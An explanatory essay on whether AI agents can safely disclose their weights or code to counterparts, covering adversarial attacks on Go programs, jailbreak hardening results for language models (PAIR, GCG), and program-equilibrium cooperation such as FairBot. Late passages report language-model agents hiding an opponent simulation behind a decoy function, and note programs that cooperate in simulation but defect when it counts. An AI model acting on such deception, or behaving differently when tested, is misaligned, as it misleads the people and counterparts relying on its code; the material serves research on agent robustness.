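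Other methods aim at equilibrium directly. Programs using counterfactual regret minimization, which adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done, have beaten professional poker players. DeepNash approximates an equilibrium in Stratego, which has a far larger game tree than Go. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO and DeepNash might discover ring attacks and train a policy to resist them, but they didn't test either method. Rudolph and colleagues found that methods of this family did no better than well-tuned general ones, which is a reason not to count on them for hardening.

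Language models are closer to the supplier's agent than Go programs are. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) hardens a model by training it in a game against an attacker model, then runs established attacks afresh on the hardened model. An attack succeeds when the model goes along with a harmful request. The success rate of PAIR, which works by exchanging readable messages with the model, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The defense helped less against GCG, which uses the model's gradients and so needs the weights that disclosure would reveal. GCG's success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. An earlier hardening method had already reduced it to 23.4%.

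### Proofs, random choice and more search

An owner could try to prove that no attack on an agent will work, instead of testing the agent against attacks. A robustness certificate is a proof that no input within a stated range changes the policy's action. The three-input policy that decided whether to cooperate had a score of 0.5. Shifting each input by up to ε changes the score by at most 3.5ε, so no shift below 0.5/3.5, or about 0.143, can flip the action. The attack that succeeded used a shift of 0.15, which is just above this bound.

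For a deep network, one method passes a range of values through each layer instead of a single number, then checks whether the final scores still favor the same action. The ranges come out too wide because the method treats each unit separately. If two units both carry the same value x, between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −2 to 2. Such errors accumulate over the layers, so the method can fail to prove that a safe policy is safe.

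Certificates also prove less than the supplier needs to know, because they cover only small changes to a known observation, such as a slightly altered camera image. The ring adversary leaves KataGo's view of the board unaltered and plays legal moves until the game reaches a position that no certificate for ordinary positions would cover. A certificate also proves only that the action stays the same, and that action may be a blunder.

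Ordinary software around the network can give firmer guarantees. KataGo's rule against passing too early and a check that blocks sales below cost both hold for every input. But such a rule only covers a failure that someone has already described exactly. After KataGo was given its rule, the next adversary trained against it won a different way, by capturing a large ring of its stones.

A supplier could also make the game smaller. The ring and gift attacks in these experiments worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11, and Tseng and colleagues expect defense to get easier as the number of possible games shrinks. If the agent takes offers only through a form with 50 prices, 20 quantities and 12 delivery months, there are 12,000 possible offers, and the supplier can test its agent on every one. If the agent's reply depends on the last three offers, there are about 1.7 trillion possible sequences,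 and testing them all takes a lot of compute.

Randomizing the agent's moves would probably not stop the ring attack, because the attack doesn't rely on predicting them exactly. Wang and colleagues found that, against KataGo searching up to 128 visits, the adversary did no better when it simulated KataGo's replies in full than when it sampled them from KataGo's network.

An owner might instead disclose several networks and pick one at random for each game. If one attack beats network A 90% of the time and network B 10% of the time, and another does the reverse, each attack wins only 50% of games against an even mixture. If a single attack wins 80% against both networks, it also wins 80% against the mixture. Go looks like the second case, since the ninth attacker beat every earlier version of the network. The attacker could also train against the mixture, which is another fixed opponent.

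More search at play time does help, as the table shows. Sixteen times as many visits cut the strongest attackers' win rates by between 17 and 38 points. Tseng and colleagues found that a network needed more extra search against the strongest attackers than to beat a copy of itself, which suggests that search was only slowly making up for a blind spot. The gift attack and the two fresh attacks weakened much faster as search increased. The owner also has to run the deeper search on every move of every game, whereas the attacker trains only once.

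### Who gets the last move

Across the nine rounds, training the network to resist the attackers took 282 GPU-days, between 8 and 85 per round. Training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The owner therefore uses nearly all its compute to find attacks rather than to fix known ones.

Before disclosure, the owner can respond to each attack it finds. After disclosure, the counterpart can search for an attack on fixed weights, and the owner can respond only by replacing the policy. The ninth attacker took 1,005 GPU-days of compute. If Tseng and colleagues had run one more defensive round, the network would probably have learned to beat that attacker in a few dozen GPU-days, and the search for an attack would have started again.

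An owner who searches for weaknesses only as hard as the counterpart does can still be exploited. Suppose an agent has 20 separate weaknesses, and a search of a given size finds each one independently with probability 0.9. The owner searches once, repairs what it finds, and discloses the weights. The chance that it has repaired all 20 is 0.9²⁰, about 12%. The counterpart needs only one weakness that the owner missed. If it runs a search of the same size, it finds any given weakness still unrepaired with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so it finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.91²⁰, about 85%.

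The calculation assumes that the two searches succeed independently. If both sides use the same methods, they will tend to find and miss the same weaknesses, which favors the owner. The Go results suggest that this advantage is small, because Tseng and colleagues used one basic method throughout and still found new rings each time.

The balance could shift toward the owner if attacks took less computing to generate. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, since each known attack is so easy to defend against. Samvelyan's search for positions that a football policy plays badly might be one way to generate them, because it needs neither gradients nor a newly trained opponent. Wang and colleagues add that retraining their adversary took more computing per point of win rate than the original attack, which suggests that a lot more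 adversarial training might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. But the counterpart could also use a more efficient way of finding attacks, and after disclosure it can use methods that the owner didn't have.

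## Cooperation between programs that read each other

Hardening leaves some risk, so an owner needs a gain from disclosure that justifies that risk. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain is the 2 points by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Game theorists have proved that two agents can earn this gain in a single encounter, without a contract or a reputation, if each is a program that reads the other before acting.

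### The game between the owners

Suppose the supplier submits program p₁ to the open-source game and the manufacturer submits p₂. Each program takes the other's text as its input, so the supplier's agent plays p₁(p₂) and the manufacturer's agent plays p₂(p₁). Write U₁(p₁, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂) for the payoffs that result. The pair is a program equilibrium if, for every program p′,

U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(p′, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₂(p₁, p′)

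Moshe Tennenholtz gave this definition in 2004, with software that does business over the internet in mind.

This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, except that the owners choose programs instead of actions. The supplier's program can therefore respond if the manufacturer switches to a program that defects.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that earns the 2 points compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if they match character for character, and otherwise it defects. (A standard programming trick lets a program reconstruct its own text.) If the supplier submits this program, the manufacturer can get the following:

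| Manufacturer submits | Supplier's agent | Manufacturer earns |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperates | 3 |
| A different program that defects | Defects | 1 |
| A different program that cooperates | Defects | 0 |

The manufacturer earns 5 only if its program defects while the supplier's agent cooperates. The supplier's agent cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which also cooperates, so the manufacturer can't earn more than 3 by switching programs. The same holds for the supplier, so two copies form a program equilibrium.

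The idea is older than Tennenholtz's definition. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to work by J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee in the 1980s. They add that Ken Binmore, who in the same decade studied players that exchange programs, still considered cooperation irrational.

Copy-matching is fragile because a program defects whenever the other program's text differs at all from its own. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment is enough to cause defection, and so is writing one program in C++ and the other in Python. An owner could add a list of other programs to accept, but would have to choose them in advance. Copy-matching therefore suits two companies that can agree beforehand to run the same file, but not a supplier and a manufacturer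 that each built their own agent.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more flexible program uses formal proofs to predict what the other program will do, however that program is written. In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof. Because programs can be encoded as numbers, statements about how they behave can be proved from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic.

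A program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot searches every text of up to k characters for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues call the version with a length limit DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

FairBot can't cooperate with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate, and its proof system is sound, meaning that it can prove only true statements. This holds however clever the other program is and however large k is. If the other program always defects, no proof that it cooperates exists at any length, so FairBot defects.

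It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has a rule for going first. It seems that both searches must run out and both programs defect. When Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% gave that answer. It is wrong if k is large enough. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, and the argument goes as follows, where "proof" means one short enough for both programs to find:

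1. The text of the two programs guarantees that if a proof exists that both cooperate, both will cooperate, because each would find the proof and act on it.
2. Logicians have a method for writing sentences that refer to themselves. Let S be the sentence "If a proof of S exists, both programs cooperate."
3. Suppose that a proof of S exists. Checking it is a mechanical calculation, so the check can itself be written out as a proof that a proof of S exists. Combined with S, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate. By step 1, they then do cooperate.
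4. Step 3 has established that if a proof of S exists, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S states, so the reasoning so far is a proof of S.
5. A proof of S therefore exists, and by step 3 both programs cooperate.

No step assumes that either program cooperates. The argument doesn't work for defection, because FairBot defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails, not when it finds a proof of defection.

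Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version with a limit, k, on proof length. The proof has to mention k, but k has few digits compared with its size (a trillion takes 13), so the proof grows much more slowly than the limit and fits once k is large enough. Critch showed that such a k exists but did not give its value.

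Two FairBots with a large enough k are also a program equilibrium. If one player switches to a program that defects, FairBot defects too and that player earns 1. A program that cooperates earns at most 3, and it earns 0 if FairBot can't prove its cooperation within k characters, since FairBot then defects. Critch and colleagues describe this as rewarding cooperation that is easy to verify.

Unlike copies, the two programs can differ in their wording, programming language and, within limits that Barasz and colleagues set out, proof system. The programs can also randomize. Critch and colleagues describe a version that cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random draws are independent. At q = 0.95, these are 90% and about 90.3%.

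FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 points when it could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. Without limits on proof length, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it exploits unconditional cooperators. An owner that discloses an always-cooperating agent thus loses to PrudentBot as it would to a plain defector.

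The practical problem is the time needed to search for a proof. Critch and colleagues use an alphabet of 100 printable characters, which allows 10²⁰⁰ texts of just 100 characters, and useful proofs are longer than that. They note that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. That helps when the owners have settled on similar designs in advance, but a program that meets an unfamiliar one needs a way to find new proofs quickly.

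### Simulating the other program

A program could run the other program and copy its action instead of proving what it will do. If both programs do this, they never finish, because each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. In Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution, a program immediately cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own text as the input and copies the action.

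When two of these programs meet with ε = 0.05, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so the chain lasts 20 runs on average. The chance that it lasts more than 100 runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both agents cooperate and earn 3.

Suppose the manufacturer submits a program that always defects. The supplier's agent cooperates 5% of the time and defects otherwise, so the manufacturer earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, far less than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation. The supplier averages 0.95, compared with 1 from mutual defection. If the manufacturer's program instead cooperates with probability q between 0 and 1, the manufacturer earns 1.2 + 2.75q − 0.95q², which increases with q and reaches 3 at q = 1. With these payoffs, the pair of programs stays an equilibrium as long as ε is at most one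 third.

This program can be exploited only slightly, and its owner sets the size of the loss by choosing ε. A smaller ε lowers the loss but lengthens the chain. At ε = 0.01, the supplier loses 0.01 points to a defector, and the chain takes 100 runs on average. Simulation only requires running the other program, so it also works on programs too complicated to prove anything about. That makes it the more natural candidate for neural networks. But a program that can tell a simulation from the real encounter could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real encounter, and earn 5 points.

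### What else the programs can hold in place

Mutual cooperation is only one of many equilibria. Tennenholtz (2004) and, for a related setting, Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) proved folk theorems. Roughly, programs can support any outcome in equilibrium that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting.

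The proof extends the copy-matching idea. The two owners agree on a plan, and each submits a program that follows the plan if the other program is the expected one and defects otherwise. An owner that deviates gets at most 1, so both stick to any plan that gives each of them more.

Some of these plans are very unfair. Under one, the supplier always cooperates and the manufacturer cooperates only 40% of the time. The supplier earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, and the manufacturer earns 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. The supplier can't improve on 1.2 by changing its program, because the manufacturer's program would then always defect. In the parts negotiation, programs can likewise sustain any price between 60 and 100.

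Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If the manufacturer's program defects whatever its input, the supplier cannot earn more than 1 with any program. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomizes remains an equilibrium when the players can read each other's programs. Disclosure therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain, and if one owner discloses first, the counterpart may use its own program to insist on a lopsided plan. The two agents can also enforce a plan that harms a third party.

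### Small changes that reverse the outcome

Even when the owners mean well, the result can depend on details that look harmless. Critch and colleagues' main example is CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), the mirror image of FairBot. It searches for a proof that the other program will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates.

Two CUPODs with a large k defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems the friendlier of the two designs and never defects against a program that cooperates. The five steps above prove this, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that both defect would make both defect, so such a proof exists, and both programs find it and defect.

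If proofs are limited to k = 10 characters, no proof fits, so two CUPODs cooperate and two FairBots defect. At this limit, CUPOD also cooperates with a program that always defects. A limit of a billion characters is enough for CUPOD to prove that the program defects, and CUPOD then defects too.

Critch and colleagues could not settle how FairBot and CUPOD play against each other, but Duclaux and colleagues did so with a symmetry argument. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns FairBot into CUPOD, and any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. So when the two programs meet, either both find the proof they search for or neither does. If both did, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which can't happen because FairBot is never exploited. Neither finds a proof, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

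Another program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Critch and colleagues set it as an easy exercise and answered that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against every program. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so if DIMCID defects, "if I cooperate, you defect" is true whatever the other program does. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem it follows that DIMCID does defect.

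These are the outcomes with the payoffs used here, for a large k:

| First program | Second program | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | 3, 3 |
| CUPOD | CUPOD | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | CUPOD | 5, 0 |
| FairBot | Always cooperates | 3, 3 |
| DIMCID | Always cooperates | 5, 0 |

Specialists misjudged one of these programs even though each is only a few lines long. Critch and colleagues warn that two organizations that cooperate mainly because they can't see into each other, and that would defect if they could predict the other's defection, may start to defect when they open up. They advise such organizations to switch to a rule like FairBot's before disclosing anything.

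### Machine-checked outcomes and partial information

Because such arguments are easy to get wrong, Duclaux and colleagues rebuilt the theory in Lean, a programming language whose core checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but Lean accepts a proof only if it is valid. The checked proofs settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs.

The other nine depend on an open question in logic. Sometimes a program cooperates only because its own search has failed, and the other program has to prove that failure before it will cooperate. It isn't known whether a proof that a search of k characters finds nothing can itself fit into about k characters. When proof length is limited, PrudentBot's cooperation with FairBot and with itself depends on the answer. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that such proofs don't fit, and repeat the analysis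 under the opposite assumption.

The experiments used eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Two programs received 2 each if both cooperated and 0 each if both defected. If only one defected, it received 3 and the other received −1. When every program could read the others in full, the equilibria fell into three groups. Both programs cooperated in every encounter in the first group, in 11 out of 18 encounters in the second, and in none in the third.

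Simulations of 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures of programs tested which group a population would reach. A program became more common when it earned more than average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot was present in every one. Under the opposite assumption about the open question, 95.9% ended in full cooperation.

In the other experiments, each program received the probability that it was facing each of the eight programs, instead of the other program's text. It cooperated if the programs it would cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. If the combined probability is 0.7, for example, a program with a caution of 0.6 cooperates and one with a caution of 0.8 defects.

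They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (opponent identified). The probabilities blurred together programs that either behaved alike or had similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium:

| Caution | Blurred by behavior | Blurred by code |
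|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly at these thresholds. With a caution of 0.8 and blurring by behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations settled on defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled instead.

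More transparency therefore brought more cooperation, and full disclosure wasn't necessary unless the programs required certainty. But programs that act on probabilities lack FairBot's guarantee. An agent with a caution of 0.6 cooperates even when there is a 30% chance that it faces a defector, and it gets the worst payoff if the other agent defects.

The experiments are also very small. The main set has eight programs, and the variants with full reading have seven to twelve. An equilibrium here means that no owner would switch to another program in the set, but a real counterpart could write any program. Adding two programs built to treat FairBot or CUPOD differently from other programs lowered the share of populations reaching full cooperation under full reading from 100% to 97.5%. Under the opposite assumption about the open question, cooperation still prevailed at high transparency, but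 there was no longer a single threshold. The experiments used no neural networks, and Duclaux and colleagues describe a gap between their toy programs and large networks.

### What the guarantee depends on

A FairBot cooperates with another FairBot and is never exploited. This result depends on four premises, and an owner who hopes to get it by disclosing a policy's weights has to ensure that all four hold.

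The program shown must be the program that runs. If the manufacturer sends the text of a FairBot but runs a defector, the supplier's agent finds a valid proof about the text, cooperates and earns 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes in definite actions are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. The text must also be complete, since a hidden instruction that alters the program's behavior has the same effect as swapping the program.

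The reader must be able to establish how the other program will behave in the encounter itself. FairBot does this by finding a proof of at most k characters in the time available, and a simulating program does it by running the other program on the input it will really face. Duclaux and colleagues note that black-box testing is not enough, because a program can behave well on the test inputs and differently on the rest. If two readers that defect by default can't establish anything about each other, each earns 1, so they miss the gain from cooperation but neither is exploited. An honest cooperator that can't be verified does worse, earning 0 against FairBot. A few lines of code can be verified in this way, but it is much harder to prove anything about a file of network weights.

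A program that reads its counterpart must be impossible to fool. FairBot is safe only because its proof system is sound, which Lin and colleagues state as an assumption when they derive that two FairBots cooperate. An error in the proof-checking software would let a counterpart present a false proof and collect the payoff of 5. A reader that judges by a learned estimate has no such guarantee, and anyone with a copy of it can search for a program that it wrongly accepts.

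Finally, the programs must stay fixed from when they are read until both have acted. FairBot is safe regardless of which owner chooses first. A manufacturer that studies the supplier's FairBot for a year before writing its own program still earns at most 3. But if the manufacturer can replace its program after the supplier's agent has read it, the proof concerns a program that is no longer in use, and the manufacturer can defect and earn 5. An agent retrained every month would need a new inspection after each update.

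## Carrying cooperation over to networks

Unlike FairBots, two agents that exchange weights can't count on finding proofs about each other. They could still make their behavior depend on each other's in some other way, but a counterpart could try to fool whatever method they use.

### Why networks don't read each other's weights

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives reasons why cooperation through full disclosure is hard to achieve in practice. Owners rarely disclose everything; a supplier that sends its weights may withhold its prompt or search settings, for example. Full disclosure also allows the many equilibria that the folk theorems describe, and in some games some of these are much worse for both players than the outcome if neither could read the other.

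The remaining problem is size. At least one of the two networks has to read a file with at least as many numbers as it has weights, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Suppose both agents have 7 billion weights. If the supplier's agent used one weight for each number in the manufacturer's file, it would have none left for bargaining. A network can reuse the same weights on different parts of its input, as language models do with text, but 7 billion numbers would be an extremely long text. In 2023 the researchers knew of no successful attempt to train a general-purpose network that reads another one in full.

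### Cooperating on a similarity score

The proposed alternative is to give each agent a single noisy score for how differently the two policies behave in the decision at hand. A low score means that the policies are alike, so an agent can cooperate with policies that resemble its own and defect against the rest. A mediator that holds both sets of weights could calculate the score, so neither company would have to show its weights to the other. The agents might also learn that they are similar less formally, for example by finding out that the same code produced both of them.

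In the researchers' example, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A lone defector gets 4, and the agent that cooperated with it gets 0. Each owner submits a policy that consists of one number, a threshold θ, and the policy cooperates if its score is no higher than θ. Each agent's score is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z

where Z is a random number between 0 and 1, with a separate draw for each agent. If both owners submit a threshold of 1, the gap between the thresholds is 0 and no score can exceed 1, so both agents cooperate and earn 3.

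Suppose the manufacturer lowers its threshold to 0.5. The gap is now 0.5, so its own score is practically always above its threshold and it defects. The supplier's agent cooperates when 0.5 + Z is at most 1, which happens half the time. The manufacturer therefore earns 4 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2.5. It avoids the cost of cooperating but loses more because the supplier's agent responds to the gap by cooperating less often.

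The last column of this table shows that the size of the temptation matters. It raises a lone defector's payoff from 4 to 5, the value used in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. The supplier's threshold stays at 1 throughout.

| Manufacturer's threshold | Manufacturer cooperates | Supplier cooperates | Manufacturer earns (lone defector gets 4) | Manufacturer earns (lone defector gets 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
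| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 | 3.125 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

With the higher temptation, the manufacturer gains by lowering its threshold to 0.75, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both agents to use a threshold of 1. The highest common threshold that is still an equilibrium is two thirds. Each agent then cooperates two thirds of the time and averages a payoff of about 2.56. Agents can therefore get most of the gain from cooperation with a noisy score, but how much they get depends on the payoffs and the noise.

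A suitable score can support every outcome that full disclosure can, including lopsided ones. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, every equilibrium of a symmetric game that no other equilibrium improves on pays both players the same, because a player that earned less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The score must treat both players alike and be lowest for copies, and a policy must be able to look as different as possible whatever action it plans to take. Each player's payoff must also be the sum of one part that depends only on its own action and another that depends only on the other player's.

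The example with a payoff of 4 meets the condition on payoffs, since cooperating always gives the other player 3 and defecting always gives the defector 1. The example with a payoff of 5 does not, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. A supplier and a manufacturer also have different actions to choose from, so someone would first have to decide what makes their policies similar.

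### What training finds

An equilibrium helps an owner only if training can reach it. The test of this used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating is itself hard to learn. Each player's action is a mathematical function. One target function counts as cooperating and another as defecting, and a function between them counts as partial cooperation. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. The score is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on random test inputs, plus noise. The two networks took turns training, each to maximize its payoff against the other's current version.

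In 26 runs from random starting weights, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Defecting is the best response to a network that does not already reward similarity, so training never pushes either network toward cooperation.

Pretraining got around this problem. Before the networks met, each trained separately to do well in two matches, one against an exact copy of itself and one against a network with random weights. In all 28 runs, this produced a network that cooperated at low scores and moved toward defection as the score rose. The pairs then trained against each other as before, and 26 of the 28 settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 runs was about −2.77, which is 56% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs in a run typically differed by 0.04.

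The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Pretraining also teaches a network to tell copies of itself from random networks, but a real counterpart is neither. A network trained to defect may look much more like a copy than a random network does. The researchers suspect that pretrained networks sometimes cooperate with overly dissimilar policies, which gives the other side too little reason to cooperate.

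The score could also be a weak point because it averages over test inputs. A manufacturer could try to match the supplier's policy on nearly all of them and differ only on the inputs that come up in the real decision. Nobody in these experiments tried to cheat the score this way.

### Agents whose behavior depends on both sets of weights

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, let both agents' weights enter each agent's decision directly. In their simplest model, an agent has a single weight, θ, and the two agents cooperate with probabilities

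p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂)

p₂ = σ(θ₂ + γθ₁)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so σ(0) is 50%, σ(2) is about 88% and σ(−2) is about 12%. The coupling γ sets how strongly an agent responds to the other's weight. When γ is 0, each agent ignores the other.

Each owner trains its own weight by small steps in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Suppose both agents start at θ = 0, where each cooperates half the time, and the supplier considers raising its weight slightly. For every percentage point this adds to its own cooperation, it adds γ points to the manufacturer's. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a point of its own cooperation costs the supplier 0.015 and a point of the manufacturer's brings it 0.035. Raising the weight pays if 0.035γ is more than 0.015, so the coupling has to exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. The general formula is

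γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Todorov and colleagues tested it on four games, with 100 values of the coupling and 20 random starts for each. The switch from defection to cooperation came close to the predicted value.

The next experiment replaced the simple formula with a small neural network that has separate sensitivities to the agent's own weight (α) and the other agent's weight (β). The same threshold now applies to the ratio β/α. When the ratio was fixed at 1.5, the agents learned to cooperate. When the sensitivities were also trained, the result depended on their starting values. Agents that started with α = 1 and β = 1.5 still learned to cooperate. Agents that started with both at 0 did not reliably do so, although the network could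 represent cooperation. Agents that learned to use the similarity score from scratch had the same difficulty.

Cooperation reached through training is not safe either. Todorov and colleagues give an example with a coupling of 0.7 and weights between −5 and 5. When both weights are at 5, both agents almost always cooperate, but an owner that moves its own weight far enough gains about 1 point.

Their formulas imply a larger loss when the weights have more room, in a case they did not test. Take a coupling of 0.8 and weights between −10 and 10. The coupling that training needs at the symmetric points, where both agents cooperate equally often, rises from 1/4 near full defection to 2/3 near full cooperation. Since 0.8 is above all of these values, two agents that start from the same weight keep raising it together, and at 10 each cooperates with near certainty. Both earn 3. Now suppose the manufacturer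 replaces its weight with −10 while the supplier's stays at 10:

| | Calculation | Cooperates | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | σ(−10 + 0.8 × 10) = σ(−2) | 12% | 4.30 |
| Supplier | σ(10 − 0.8 × 10) = σ(2) | 88% | 0.49 |

The supplier's agent responds to the change, but far too weakly. Training doesn't reveal this because it covers only small changes. If the manufacturer lowers its weight from 10 to 0, its payoff changes by less than a thousandth of a point, and nearly all of the gain comes from lowering the weight below −5. A counterpart that has the supplier's file can immediately try any value.

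Two agents that start from different weights may not get that far. With weights of 4 and 2, for example, both cooperate more than 99% of the time, but the owner of the agent with weight 2 gains by lowering that weight, so training starts to move the agent back toward defection.

If the coupling is at least 1, lowering the manufacturer's weight reduces the supplier's cooperation at least as much as the manufacturer's, so the manufacturer can no longer profit from lowering it. Between 3/7 and 1, training can produce cooperation that the supplier's response is too weak to protect. An owner that has trained a cooperative agent should therefore test it as an attacker would, by training a counterpart freely against a frozen copy.

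### Learners that anticipate each other

Access to the other side's weights can also change how an agent learns. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) studies pairs of agents that predict each other the way Oesterheld's simulating program does. Each agent learns four probabilities: how often it simulates the other, how often it cooperates when it doesn't simulate, how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, and how often it cooperates after predicting defection. It must act without simulating at least 0.1% of the time, so that the chain of predictions ends.

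The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each agent 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 40 and the agent it exploited got 0. Ordinary learners, which improve their own payoff as if the other agent's policy were fixed, ended up always defecting. Even when Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's program, their cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. Against an agent that nearly always returns the cooperation it predicts, always cooperating scores slightly higher than simulating and copying, because it avoids occasional retaliation. Each learner therefore drifts toward cooperating regardless of what the other does, and the other then has no reason to keep cooperating.

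Opponent-aware learners avoided this outcome. They used a method called LOLA, in which agent A calculates the training step it expects agent B to take and chooses its own step with that in mind. Instead of improving its payoff V_A(θ_A, θ_B), it improves

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η ∇V_B(θ_A, θ_B))

where θ_A and θ_B are the two agents' parameters, ∇V_B is the direction in which B can raise its own payoff by changing θ_B, and η is the size of the step that A expects. A needs B's parameters and payoffs to calculate this. After 1,000 steps, two such learners averaged nearly 30 points each when η was about three times the true step size. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite this study as showing that transparent learners do not reach cooperation, but that is true only of the ordinary ones.

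The benefit mostly disappeared in the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each got 30 if both swerved and lost 30 if both went straight. If only one swerved, it got 0 and the other got 40. When two ordinary learners played, one always ended up swerving for the other, so they averaged 20. In some pairings, an opponent-aware learner that expected larger learning steps pushed the other into swerving and earned close to 40. When both used the most successful setting for LOLA, they averaged about 21. Two learners that used a simplified version of the formula and expected very large learning steps both went straight, because each expected the other to swerve.

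Bargaining over a price is more like the game of chicken than the Prisoner's Dilemma, since both companies want a deal but each prefers a different one. If Hutter's results carry over, mutual access to weights would help the companies keep promises such as reserving capacity but would do little to settle the price. But Hutter's agents had only a few parameters. A LOLA learner calculates how its own training step would change the other agent's next one, which takes much more compute when each side has billions of weights.

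### Language models that exchange code

Agents can also exchange programs instead of weights. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, language models wrote Python programs to play on their behalf, and each program received its opponent's source code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models understand such code by collecting 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked models to predict from the code alone whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. After the researchers removed comments and informative class names, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model, predicted correctly for 88% of the programs. When they also replaced every other name with random characters, it still predicted correctly for 84%. Models did worse on programs that randomize.

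Nobody had written those programs to mislead a reader. In another experiment, the researchers told some agents that they could deceive their opponents through their code. One of these agents planned to hide a simulation of the opponent's reply behind a decoy function with a harmless name, and asked for comments describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule. The final program left out the decoy and the comments but kept the simulation under a bland name. Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents overall, but each agent could see the previous round's code and adjust to it, which a victim could not do in a single encounter.

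The researchers also had DeepSeek-V3 write programs that cooperate with programs similar to themselves, without any coordination between the two sides. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This is encouraging compared with copy-matching, but the programs could see the earlier rounds, so some of the cooperation may have come from ordinary reciprocity rather than from reading code.

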